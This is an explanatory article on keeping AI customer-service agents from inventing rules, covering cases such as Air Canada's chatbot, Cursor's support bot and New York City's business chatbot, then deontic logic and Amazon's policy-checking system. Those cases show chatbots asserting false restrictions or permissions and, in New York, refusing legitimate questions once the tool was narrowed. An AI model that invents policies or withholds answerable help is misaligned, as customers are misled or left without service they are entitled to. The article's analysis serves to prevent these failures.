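# Keeping AI agents from inventing rules: encoded policies, retrieved text and trained restraint

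## What an invented rule is, and what it would take to prevent one

Companies and public bodies now use AI systems to answer questions about their own rules, such as whether a customer can have a refund, what a subscription allows, or which permits a shop needs. Many of these systems run on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly. An AI agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as looking up a booking or paying a refund.

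An invented rule is an obligation, prohibition, permission or entitlement that an agent asserts but that the authoritative source does not contain or imply. That source might be a statute, an airline's tariff or a company's current policy. Agents can invent rules partly because of how language models work, since a plausible refund policy and a real one contain much the same words.

An invented rule can favour the customer or harm the customer. Two widely reported cases went opposite ways.

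### Air Canada and Cursor

According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt searched Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on November 11, 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. A chatbot on the site answered that someone who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The answer linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, where the policy ruled out reductions requested after travel was complete. Moffatt bought a one-way ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and another back for $845.38. An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare was about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the difference on November 17, and Air Canada refused to pay it, though one of its representatives later conceded that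 the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and it counted the chatbot among them. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". A chatbot is part of the company's website, he reasoned, and the company is responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He found negligent misrepresentation, which means that a business that owed its customer care made an untrue statement carelessly, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (His total for what Moffatt had paid is ten dollars less than the two fares he lists, so the award is probably ten dollars short.)

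The case probably isn't an example of a language model making something up, though people often cite it as one. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had given no information about the nature of its chatbot. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an airline spokesperson said outside the hearing that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI was available. If that is right, a person most likely wrote the faulty sentence.

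The decision also gives companies no standard for testing their chatbots. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, regretted how little it contains about why the tribunal found Air Canada negligent. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the authoritative source, but did not file the relevant part, so Rivers was left to compare the chatbot's answer with a web page. The case is good authority, at small-claims level, that a company answers for its chatbot, but it is poor evidence about how chatbots go wrong.

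A language model invented a rule while answering customer support email for Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the startup Anysphere. In April 2025, Cursor users found that the software was logging them out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that those who wrote to support got an email from the AI, signed "Sam", which described the logouts as expected behaviour under a new policy. The email, which eWeek quoted, presented "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but no such limit existed.

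Michael Truell, a cofounder, apologised publicly and wrote that customers were free to use Cursor on several machines. The real cause seems to have been a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections, according to a report in The Register reproduced in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Users had asked about a malfunction, and a policy happened to be a believable explanation for it. Truell added that the company had refunded the developer who raised the problem and now labelled AI-written support emails. By then some users said they had cancelled.

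A customer who relies on a false entitlement will eventually claim it, and the company will find out, but one who meets a false restriction may obey it or leave without complaining. Cursor's customers were software developers who compared their experiences on public forums, so the company learned of its error within days. A company with less talkative customers might not have, so complaints are likely to understate the number of invented restrictions.

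### New York City's chatbot

Public bodies have had the same trouble. In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners with city rules. Speaking about the tool on a panel, Kevin Kim, then the city's commissioner for small business services, said of the Air Canada episode, "That can't happen to government," according to a recording that The Markup (2024) obtained.

Reporters at The Markup and a local newsroom, THE CITY, tested New York City's AI chatbot in 2024 and got answers that would have led businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) lists several: employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. These invented permissions are arguably worse than a mistaken refund promise, because a person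 who relies on one may face a penalty and may harm a third party, such as a tenant or waiter.

The city kept the chatbot online, added a warning not to treat its answers as legal advice, and narrowed the range of questions it would take. But it then failed to answer legitimate questions. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes auditors asking how to dispose of business trash. The chatbot apologized that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. In a sample of 48 questions that the city's own staff thought the chatbot should have handled, it left 23 unanswered. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said cutting it could save money. The city had taken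 it down by February 4.

### What courts have decided since

Later rulings have mostly agreed with the tribunal. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a cosmetic clinic responsible for a website chatbot that had credited the clinic's two managing doctors with specialist titles they do not hold. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets that ruling and Moffatt's as possible signs that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable for their own chatbots' statements, though the Hamm court allowed an appeal. The same month a Munich court, in LG München I (2026), treated Google's AI-written search summaries as Google's own content. In June Google was preparing to appeal. A Chinese court ruled in favor of the provider of a chatbot that had given a student false information about a university and promised 100,000 yuan if the information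 proved wrong. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* explains that the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the provider, and that the provider was not at fault because it had warned users and taken precautions. An important difference from Moffatt is that this chatbot was describing another organization's campus, whereas Air Canada's was describing the airline's own fares. DLA Piper knew of no comparable decision in the United States as of June 2026, but a 2025 California law already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

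### Four ways to get a rule wrong

Cursor's device limit is the simplest kind of invented rule. The AI agent made up all of it, and none of the company's documents contained anything like it.

Air Canada's case is subtler. The airline does offer bereavement fares, and most of the chatbot's answer was true, but it was wrong about the condition that the passenger must ask before travel is complete. An answer that drops a condition or an exception is harder to catch than a complete fabrication, because anyone who looks for support will find a passage that closely resembles it. The missing words may also be elsewhere, in a definition or a footnote several pages later.

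An agent can also apply a real rule to the wrong case. The Hamm judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW published after winning the case, contains a close parallel, although it concerns a professional title and not a rule. The clinic had at some point advertised on its website that other doctors who worked there were specialists in plastic surgery, but it had never made that claim about its two managing doctors. The chatbot did, and when a user asked further, it gave two more specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. The clinic maintained that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own web texts and answers to common questions, none of which contained anything false about the two men. The association did not accept that account. If that account is accurate, the chatbot gave three wrong answers in a row, each followed by an offer to book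 an appointment, even though it had only correct text to draw on.

The clinic repaired its chatbot by adding an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that deleted the word from the output. The court took the ease of this repair as proof that the clinic had control over the chatbot all along. The repair is a crude way to prevent false statements, since the filter would also delete the word from a true statement about a colleague who is a specialist.

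Finally, a rule may be out of date. The New York chatbot's answer about cash would presumably have been correct before the 2020 law, though it is unclear whether old text caused the error. Outdated rules are hard to catch because the supporting passage is genuine and covers the case. Comparing the answer with the text will not reveal the problem if the text is an old copy.

### How a claim can stand to a rulebook

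To prevent invented rules, a designer needs more than a division of answers into true and false. Take a simple bereavement rule, much tidier than any real airline's:

*A passenger who flies because a parent, grandparent, sibling, spouse or child has died pays the reduced fare if the passenger asks for it before departure, and otherwise pays the full fare.*

Suppose an agent is about to say that a particular passenger is entitled to something. The claim can relate to the rulebook in five ways.

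| Relation | Example | A fitting reply |
|---|---|---|
| The claim follows | A passenger whose grandmother has died asks for the reduced fare two days before the flight. | Yes. |
| The rules exclude the claim | The same passenger first asks a week after flying home. | No, because the request came after departure. |
| The claim depends on facts not given | A passenger asks before departure and mentions only "a death in the family". | Ask who died. |
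| The rules are silent | A passenger with a reduced-fare ticket wants to move it to a later flight free of charge. | The rule does not cover changes; pass the question to someone who can decide. |
| The rules conflict | A second page, also in force, allows requests for 90 days after purchase, and a passenger asks after flying. | The two pages disagree; someone with authority must settle which one governs. |

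The rules entail a claim when it follows from them and the stated facts. A claim is undetermined when the rules and facts neither entail it nor exclude it, as with both the passenger who has not named the relative and the passenger who wants to change flights. Logicians define these relations exactly, which matters once a program has to tell them apart. In practice, the two undetermined cases are very different for the passenger. One more question resolves the case of the relative, but no question can resolve the flight change, because the rules don't contain an answer.

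An agent that must always answer yes or no will invent a rule in some of these cases, however well it reads the text. Whether it tells the passenger with the unnamed relative that the fare applies or that it doesn't, it will be making an unsupported claim.

Real disputes contain more of these gaps than they seem to at first. Moffatt flew to Toronto on November 12, applied for the refund on November 17 and had a ticket home for November 18. The policy on Air Canada's page did not allow requests after travel was complete. Travel was arguably complete for the outward ticket, but Moffatt had not yet used the return ticket, and the sentence that the tribunal cites from the page seems to leave room for the reduced fare on that one. Rivers did not need to settle this because he decided the case on the chatbot's answer. But an agent that had read the page perfectly and told Moffatt flatly that both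 tickets were ineligible might also have claimed more than the page supports.

### Measuring whether a safeguard works

The New York office that ran the chatbot and the auditors who examined it disagreed about how often it was right. The office put its accuracy above 95 percent, using a count of recorded prompts. The auditors divided by the number of questions asked instead, and got between 84.8 and 92.7 percent for August 2025. The two also disagreed about complaints. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 (71 percent) gave it a thumbs down. The office preferred a figure of about 2.25 percent, which is roughly 50 divided by the more than 2,200 questions asked in those two months. By that measure, everyone who didn't rate an answer counts as satisfied.

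Research on safeguards uses more precise measures, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose an agent drafts answers to 100 refund questions, and 80 drafts are correct while 20 contain an invented rule. A checker, either a program or a person, decides which drafts reach the customer. It approves 50 drafts, of which 48 are correct and two contain an invented rule. Those two are false approvals, meaning the checker accepted answers that the source does not support.

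Precision is the share of approved answers that are correct, here 48 out of 50, or 96 percent. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker approves, here 48 out of 80, or 60 percent. Researchers at Amazon measure soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are false approvals. With two false approvals in 100 decisions, soundness is 98 percent.

Any of these figures can look good even when the system is bad. A checker that approves nothing is useless, but it has perfect soundness, with zero recall. The checker in the example holds back 50 drafts, 32 of which were correct answers that customers could have had at once. If staff handle everything it holds back, they will answer half of all the questions.

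Soundness also depends heavily on how good the drafts were to begin with. Suppose a better agent gets 98 drafts in 100 right. A checker that approves every draft then makes two false approvals in 100 decisions and has a soundness of 98 percent, the same as the checker above that actually checked its drafts. A soundness figure therefore means little without the share of wrong answers in the test. The word has a stricter meaning in logic, where a sound method of proof never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Soundness in Amazon's sense is measured by counting errors on a set of test questions, so a score of 98 percent carries no such guarantee.

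### Three approaches

Engineers and researchers have tried three main ways to keep invented rules out of an agent's answers. The first is to translate the rulebook into a formal language, producing an encoded policy. A solver, a program that determines what follows from a set of formal statements, then checks the agent's answer or works it out. The second is retrieval, in which software finds the relevant passages of the source and gives them to the model before it answers. A grounding check then tests whether those passages support each claim in the answer. The third is to train the agent to state only what it can support and otherwise to abstain or pass the question to a person with authority to decide it, even when a confident answer would please the customer or close a sale.

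## The case for writing the rules in logic

An agent has invented a rule if the authoritative source neither states nor implies it. It is easy to check whether a text states a rule but harder to check whether it implies one. The best argument for encoded policies is that logic gives "implies" an exact meaning. Once someone has translated a rulebook into a finite list of formal statements, a solver can determine whether any claim in the same vocabulary follows from those statements and the facts.

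The simple bereavement rule in the previous section comes down to two statements:

- If a close relative has died and the passenger asks before departure, the reduced fare applies.
- If a close relative has died and the passenger does not ask before departure, the reduced fare does not apply.

Suppose a passenger's grandmother has died and the passenger asked two days before the flight. A solver tests the claim that the reduced fare applies by searching for a counterexample, a case where the rules and facts are true but the claim is false. There is none, so the claim follows. If the passenger has mentioned only "a death in the family", the solver finds a counterexample, such as the death of a cousin. It also finds cases where the reduced fare applies, so the claim is undetermined.

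An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the system that Amazon built to check chatbot answers in this way. They argue that policy documents suit logic because they already consist of rule-like statements, such as one granting a refund if the airline cancels the flight. To let people inspect the result, the system returns the rules responsible when it decides that a claim follows from the policy or is ruled out by it, and a sceptic can run those rules through a separate theorem prover. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, add that changing the tone of the question or the order of the rules can change a language model's answer, whereas a solver given the same facts returns the same result.

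Translating a policy into logic can also expose gaps in its wording. When An and colleagues encoded Ryanair's refund policy, they found it unclear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it, and whether a passenger who took a flight that left five hours late could still claim a refund. A chatbot working from the prose might well have answered both questions without detecting the ambiguity.

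These guarantees apply to the encoded policy. If the translation is wrong, the solver will reason perfectly from the wrong rules.

The idea is much older than language models. In 1986 Sergot, Sadri and colleagues argued in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that much statute law is essentially definitional. Their example was an act that defines who is a British citizen. According to COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022), their proof of concept covered parts of the act and used Prolog, a programming language built from facts and if-then rules. But many of the rules that agents have to explain set out what an airline must do or what its staff may do, rather than define something, and ordinary logic has no symbols for "must" and "may".

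### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic supplies those symbols. Its modern form goes back to work that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. If *p* stands for "the airline pays a refund", then O*p* means "it is obligatory that the airline pays a refund". The sign ¬ means "not", so O¬*p* means that the airline must not pay one. P stands for permission and F for prohibition, and any one of the three operators is enough to define the other two:

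| Meaning | Using obligation | Using permission | Using prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* is obligatory | O*p* | ¬P¬*p* | F¬*p* |
| *p* is permitted | ¬O¬*p* | P*p* | ¬F*p* |
| *p* is forbidden | O¬*p* | ¬P*p* | F*p* |

Under these definitions, a refund is permitted whenever there is no obligation to withhold it. That is a large assumption when the policy doesn't address the case.

The benchmark system is standard deontic logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets it out, it consists of ordinary propositional logic plus three principles, in which the arrow means "if ... then":

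- O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If staff must see to it that they issue a receipt whenever they charge a fee, and they must charge the fee, then they must issue the receipt.
- O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. By the definitions in the table, this is the same as O*p* → P*p*, so whatever is obligatory is permitted.
- If logic alone proves *p*, it also proves O*p*. This makes trivial truths obligatory, such as "the airline pays or it does not". Logicians keep the principle mostly because it is convenient.

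The standard interpretation of these formulas uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could go. A world is acceptable if everything obligatory happens in it, and at least one acceptable world is always assumed to exist. A refund is obligatory if the airline pays it in every acceptable world, permitted if the airline pays it in at least one, and forbidden if the airline pays it in none. The second principle follows because, if the airline pays in every acceptable world and at least one exists, it cannot also fail to pay in all of them.

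The actual world may not be acceptable, so the system does not include the principle O*p* → *p*, which would mean that people always do what they must.

Standard deontic logic also proves some things that nobody would say. "The airline pays a refund" logically implies "the airline pays a refund or issues a voucher". The third principle makes that implication obligatory, and the first then turns an obligation to pay a refund into an obligation to pay a refund or issue a voucher. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross raised this problem in 1941 with an obligation to mail a letter, which implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. Some logicians reply that the conclusion is true but misleading, since nobody who knew that the letter had to be mailed would put it that way. That reply doesn't help a designer of customer service agents much, because a passenger who hears "we must refund you or give you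 a voucher" will think that the airline has a choice, even though the statement follows from the rules.

### Duties that arise from broken duties

Many rules apply only after someone has broken another rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a library whose borrowers must return books by the due date and must pay a fine if they don't. Logicians call the duty to pay the fine a contrary-to-duty obligation. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot represent such duties properly. His example has four sentences:

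| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | O(*go*) |
| It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(*go* → *tell*) |
| If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬*go* → O(¬*tell*) |
| Jones does not go. | ¬*go* |

All four can be true together. But O(*go*) and O(*go* → *tell*) give O(*tell*), by the receipt principle above. Since Jones does not go, the conditional ¬*go* → O(¬*tell*) gives O(¬*tell*). So Jones must tell the neighbours and must not tell them, which contradicts the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

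Moving the O does not solve the problem, because one of the sentences then follows from another, whereas in English none of the four does. If the third sentence becomes O(¬*go* → ¬*tell*), the contradiction disappears, but the formula already follows from O(*go*). In every acceptable world Jones goes, so a conditional about what he does if he stays at home is trivially true in all of them. O(¬*go* → *tell*) follows for the same reason, so the rewritten sentence gives Jones no guidance once he has stayed at home. Rewriting the second sentence as *go* → O(*tell*) fails in a similar way, because it follows from the fact that Jones does not go.

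The usual remedy is a new operator for conditional obligation. O(*q* | *p*) means "if *p*, then *q* is obligatory", and it does not break down into a plain O and an ordinary "if". One way to define it is to rank worlds from better to worse, instead of only dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable. Then O(*q* | *p*) is true if *q* holds in the best of the worlds where *p* holds. For Jones, the ranking might be:

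1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and tells them nothing.
4. He stays at home after telling them he is coming.

In the best world overall he goes and tells them, so he ought to do both. In the best world where he stays at home he doesn't tell them, so O(¬*tell* | ¬*go*) is also true. The two duties don't contradict each other because they come from different sets of worlds.

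Logicians still disagree about when a conditional duty becomes an actual one. Some say it does as soon as its condition is true. James Forrester's 1984 example makes this hard to accept: if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If Doe is going to kill her, it would follow that he ought to do so gently, even though he could still refrain. But if conditional duties never become actual, it is hard to see what use they are. Many logicians therefore say that a conditional duty becomes actual only once its condition is settled, for example when it is too late for Jones to go.

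This compromise fits company policies well. Suppose an airline must pay refunds within seven days and owes interest if it pays later. If an employee expects on day three that the airline will miss the deadline, the airline does not owe interest yet and still has to pay the refund on time. If the refund is still unpaid on day eight, the condition is settled and the airline owes interest.

### Exceptions and the passenger who was left behind

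A late payment breaks the seven-day rule but the rule still applies, whereas an exception would stop it from applying. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some proposed solutions to Chisholm's problem blur this difference by treating Jones's original duty as overridden when Jones has in fact violated it. Someone encoding the policy could make the same mistake by writing the interest rule as an exception to the deadline. Under that encoding, an airline that paid after seven days would owe interest but would not have broken the deadline.

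The refund policy that An and colleagues encoded contains a genuine exception. Near the start, it rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. Later it lists special circumstances in which such passengers can have one, including when the airline has denied them boarding. The automatic translation produced these two rules:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund.
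- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger is eligible for a refund.

An airline denies a passenger boarding, and the passenger later asks about the flight, which operated without them. The correct answer is that they are eligible. But the general rule makes them ineligible and the denied-boarding rule makes them eligible, so the rules and the facts contradict each other. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so a solver that continued could prove any claim. Amazon's system tests for contradictions before it tests the claim, and it labelled the correct answer "Impossible".

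The two rules contradict each other only in a case like this passenger's. Together, they imply that nobody who was denied boarding ever missed a flight that operated. A badly encoded exception thus becomes a false statement about the world, which a reviewer reading the rules one at a time could easily miss.

The simplest repair is to narrow the general rule so that a passenger is not eligible if the flight operated, the passenger did not travel *and the airline did not deny boarding*. Only the denied-boarding rule then applies to our passenger, and it gives the right answer. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) describes the general method, which is to negate the condition of the overriding rule and add it to the rule that gives way. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system that likewise compiles whole chains of exceptions, of the form "A unless B, unless C", into plain implications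 for a solver. The result is correct, but someone has to edit the general rule every time an exception appears later in the document, and exceptions to exceptions soon make its conditions hard to read.

Defeasible logic leaves the general rule alone. A defeasible rule, written with a double arrow, supports its conclusion unless a stronger rule opposes it. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), which uses such rules to govern robots, defines a theory as three things: a set of facts, a set of strict and defeasible rules, and a relation, written >, that ranks one rule above another. The refund policy becomes:

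- *general*: flight operated, passenger did not travel ⇒ not eligible
- *denied*: airline denied boarding ⇒ eligible
- *denied* > *general*

A conclusion must be supported by a rule whose conditions are met. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must either have unmet conditions or, as *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) explains, be defeated by an applicable rule. Both refund rules apply to our passenger, but *denied* outranks *general*, so the passenger is eligible. Without the ranking, neither rule would defeat the other and neither conclusion would follow. This question would stay open, but the conflict would not affect other questions.

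Defeasible deontic logic adds obligation and permission, so a rule's conclusion can be that the airline *must* pay or *may* pay. Standard deontic logic, by contrast, cannot rank duties. Two conflicting obligations are inconsistent in it, and without the principle that excludes such conflicts, any conflict would make everything obligatory.

Answer set programming reaches the same result using a special kind of "not". In these three lines, the sign :- means "if":

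```
eligible   :- denied_boarding.
exception  :- denied_boarding.
ineligible :- operated, stayed_behind, not exception.
```

Here "not exception" means that nothing in the program establishes an exception. Given that the flight operated, the passenger stayed behind and the airline denied boarding, the solver derives an exception. The exception blocks the last line, and the solver returns "eligible". Nair and colleagues chose this kind of program to encode policies partly because it can reason from defaults.

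The narrowed implication and the defaults agree about our passenger, but they give different results when the passenger writes only, "My flight operated and I didn't travel. Can I have a refund?" Under the narrowed implication the answer is undetermined, because the airline might have denied boarding. The default program finds no sign of an exception and returns "ineligible". Nair and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the program gives the most likely outcome when a question is incomplete. A human clerk might also start from the general rule. But if the passenger was denied boarding, the agent has refused a refund that the policy grants. For preventing invented rules, the narrowed implication seems safer, unless the default program also asks about the exceptions it has not ruled out. Nair and colleagues suggest asking users for missing facts.

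### What the rule languages can express

An organization that encodes its rules can choose among many languages. The six here range from standards designed for legal texts to general tools for programmers.

| Language | Main purpose | Obligation and permission | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalRuleML | Exchanging legal rules between computer systems | Built in | Built in, as defeasible rules |
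| ODRL | Stating terms of use for digital content and data | Built in, as permissions, prohibitions and duties | The author chooses whether permissions or prohibitions win a conflict, or whether it voids the policy |
| Catala | Turning statutes into programs | None | Built in, as a general case with exceptions |
| OpenFisca | Calculating taxes and benefits | None | The programmer writes them into each formula |
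| SMT-LIB | Giving problems to solvers | None | The encoder writes them into each rule's conditions |
| Prolog | General logic programming | None built in | The programmer uses "not provable" as a condition |

LegalRuleML and ODRL stay closest to the way lawyers write. In ODRL, a duty can carry a second duty that applies if someone neglects the first, which is Chisholm's pattern. But both are mainly formats for recording rules, and a separate program has to draw the conclusions. Catala and OpenFisca calculate results directly. They suit a benefits office working out how much a family should receive, and they don't need to represent "must" because their output is an amount or a status.

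SMT-LIB looks the least like a legal text. The part of it that Amazon uses has whole and real numbers, arithmetic, yes-or-no values and lists of named options. It cannot express "for every", because An and colleagues found that policies written for people seldom need complex statements of that kind. SMT-LIB's great advantage here is that a solver can work from incomplete facts and return that a claim is undetermined. The other programming languages tend to assume an answer when information is missing. OpenFisca uses default values for missing inputs. Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If a Prolog program has no rule about changing flights, it will answer "no" when asked whether a passenger may change flights for free, and an agent that passed this on as company policy would be inventing a prohibition.

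The boundaries in the table are not fixed, since programmers can add features that a language lacks. *LOGicalThought* (2025) has a language model write labelled rules in ErgoAI, a logic programming language, and declare which rules override others. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) treats both the best logic for norms and the best way for legal experts to write in it as open questions.

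### Doing without "must" and "may"

Amazon's system represents a passenger's refund eligibility as a yes-or-no variable and has no deontic operators, which mark what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Many working systems are built this way. Whether the lack of these operators matters depends on the kind of rule.

*Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) explains the logician Marek Sergot's distinction between rules that define a status and rules of conduct. People can choose to break a rule of conduct, but they cannot disobey a definition, such as that of a British citizen or the rule that a passenger who asks before departure is eligible for the reduced fare. An ordinary variable therefore seems sufficient for questions about eligibility. Even a text full of "shall" and "must" may not need deontic operators. *Deontic logic in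 the representation of law* (1992) blamed much of the disagreement about deontic logic in law on too much attention to the surface wording of statutes. The same paper argued that deontic logic becomes important when one has to reason about the difference between what ought to happen and what does.

Governatori's central objection concerning rules of conduct is that a violation is not an inconsistency. Suppose an encoder writes the payment deadline as the plain implication "if a passenger is eligible, the airline pays within seven days." If an eligible passenger still hasn't been paid on day ten, the facts contradict the rule, and the solver reports that the situation is impossible instead of working out what the airline owes.

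A defender of ordinary variables can reasonably reply by adding another variable. If the passenger is eligible and the airline has not paid within seven days, the airline is in breach; if it is in breach, it owes interest. These rules produce no contradiction, and the solver can derive the interest. The approach also has respectable theory behind it. The logician Alan Ross Anderson defined "*p* is obligatory" as "necessarily, if not *p*, then some demand has been violated", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a closely related definition recovers all the theorems of standard deontic logic. But the word "necessarily" is essential, because a conditional with a false condition is always true, so with a plain "if" everything that happens would count as obligatory. A breach variable can therefore record that someone broke a rule, but it doesn't define obligation.

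Governatori also constructed a harder case, a fictional privacy law with three provisions. The first forbids collecting personal information without a court order. The second excuses illegal collection if the information is destroyed before anyone looks at it. The third forbids collecting medical information without permission to collect personal information. An organization without a court order collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information unread. Its collection of personal information is excused but was never permitted, so it broke the law by collecting medical information.

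Governatori tried to express this in linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually" but none for "must" or "may". He translated "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "eventually happens". The medical provision then becomes "if the organization never collects personal information, it never collects medical information". The organization in the story satisfies this because it did collect personal information, so its illegal collection counts as permission to collect medical information.

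Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the mistake was translating "permitted" as "will eventually happen". They wrote three formulas in the same temporal logic that sort every possible course of events into fully compliant, compensated and violating. These formulas classify the organization's conduct as a violation, which shows that a logic without deontic operators can handle the case correctly.

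But they started from a list of compliant situations that Governatori had already worked out. The formulas encode the results of that reasoning and leave out the link between the medical provision and permission to collect personal information. If the legislature later allowed collection with the person's consent, a deontic encoding would need one new rule to grant that permission, and permission to collect medical information would follow from it. In the temporal version, someone would have to revise all three formulas. The main drawback of doing without deontic operators is therefore maintenance, which gets harder as more rules depend on other permissions and duties.

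Some experimental evidence suggests that built-in operators help language models too. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) asked two models to translate 103 reasoning problems, many from medical ethics, into different logics. A theorem prover then checked whether each explanation supported its conclusion, and the model could revise a failed explanation up to three times. The best combination was GPT-4o with the modal logic KD, which is essentially standard deontic logic. It produced a valid explanation for 80 of the 103 problems (77.67 percent). In KD, "obligatory" implies "permitted" automatically, whereas in first-order logic someone has to add that step as a separate assumption. But first-order logic led to fewer syntax errors than the more elaborate deontic logics, and it did best on commonsense problems. The test also measured whether a model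 could produce an explanation that the prover accepted, which is quite different from whether an agent describes a refund policy correctly. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

Deontic operators also miss some distinctions that matter. "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" is sensible advice, but it is a contradiction in standard deontic logic if "ought" is read as obligation and "can" as permission. A policy that separates what staff *should* do from what they *must* do would have the same problem.

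The most dangerous loss for an agent that answers customers is probably a simpler one. Suppose a policy lets staff refund a missed flight at their discretion. If the only variable is "refund eligible", the encoder has to set it to true or false. If it is true, the agent invents an entitlement by promising money that staff are free to withhold, and if it is false, the agent refuses a refund that staff could have granted. Two ordinary yes-or-no variables, "refund required" and "refund allowed", are enough to avoid both errors, with a rule that whatever is required is allowed. But an encoder will use two only after noticing that "may" and "must" mean different things in the policy.

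## Checking an agent's answers against an encoded policy

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, has sold Automated Reasoning checks since August 2025 as part of Bedrock Guardrails, its safeguards for AI applications. A company uploads a policy document, and the service translates it into logic that can be reused for every later check. Language models do most of the encoding, and people review the result only if the company wants them to. Each time the company's chatbot drafts an answer, the service also translates the question and answer into logic, and a solver tests them against the policy.

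In both translations, a language model turns ordinary text into formal logic, a process called autoformalization. The solver's verdict depends on both, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a page of the product manual, says the translation of an answer "may contain errors". Byron Cook, an Amazon vice president who helped build the system, says in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (Werner, 2026) that getting autoformalization right is one of the biggest challenges in the field. Much of the system's design is meant to catch translation errors.

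### From a document to rules

An and colleagues explain that the system first cuts the document into spans, because language models reason less reliably over long texts full of distracting detail. For each span, a model picks out the statements that are definite enough to formalize and writes them in SMT-LIB, the solver language described in the previous section. The output consists of variables, their types and rules. One rule from an invented park's price list is:

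```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
```

SMT-LIB puts each operator before the things it applies to, so this means "if it is low season, the admission fee equals 0.75 times the base fee." Each variable also has a plain-English description, such as "Whether the admission day is in the low season". If the model writes something malformed, the system returns the error message and the model tries again.

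Two spans may use different names for the same thing. If one produces a variable called `flightCancelled` and the other produces `isCancelled`, a rule about one variable will have no effect on the other. The system turns each variable into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merges variables whose embeddings are very similar. It also renames variables that share a name but differ in meaning, rewrites the rules to match, and deletes duplicate rules. A mistaken merge could be hard to spot because each rule might still look sensible on its own.

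People can then vet the encoded policy. A linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns, reports unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules unconnected to the others. Reviewers can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in structured English. Fixed templates produce the English version, so a language model can't introduce new mistakes. Since February 2026, reviewers have also been able to trace the rules back to the original text, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026).

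AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends two kinds of test. In the first, the solver generates scenarios that the rules allow, and a reviewer decides whether they should be possible. If parental leave requires a year of service but a scenario includes an eligible employee with three months, a rule is wrong or missing. In the second, reviewers write a question and answer with the verdict they expect, which tests the translation from text into logic as well as the rules. If the question contains "2 years" and the system records two months, the rules may be correct, but the variable's description should explain that it counts months.

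### From an answer to a verdict

The service translates each question and answer into pairs of premises and conclusions. In "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise is that the visitor has at least $50, and the conclusion is that the park allows entry. A long answer may produce several pairs, and the solver checks each separately.

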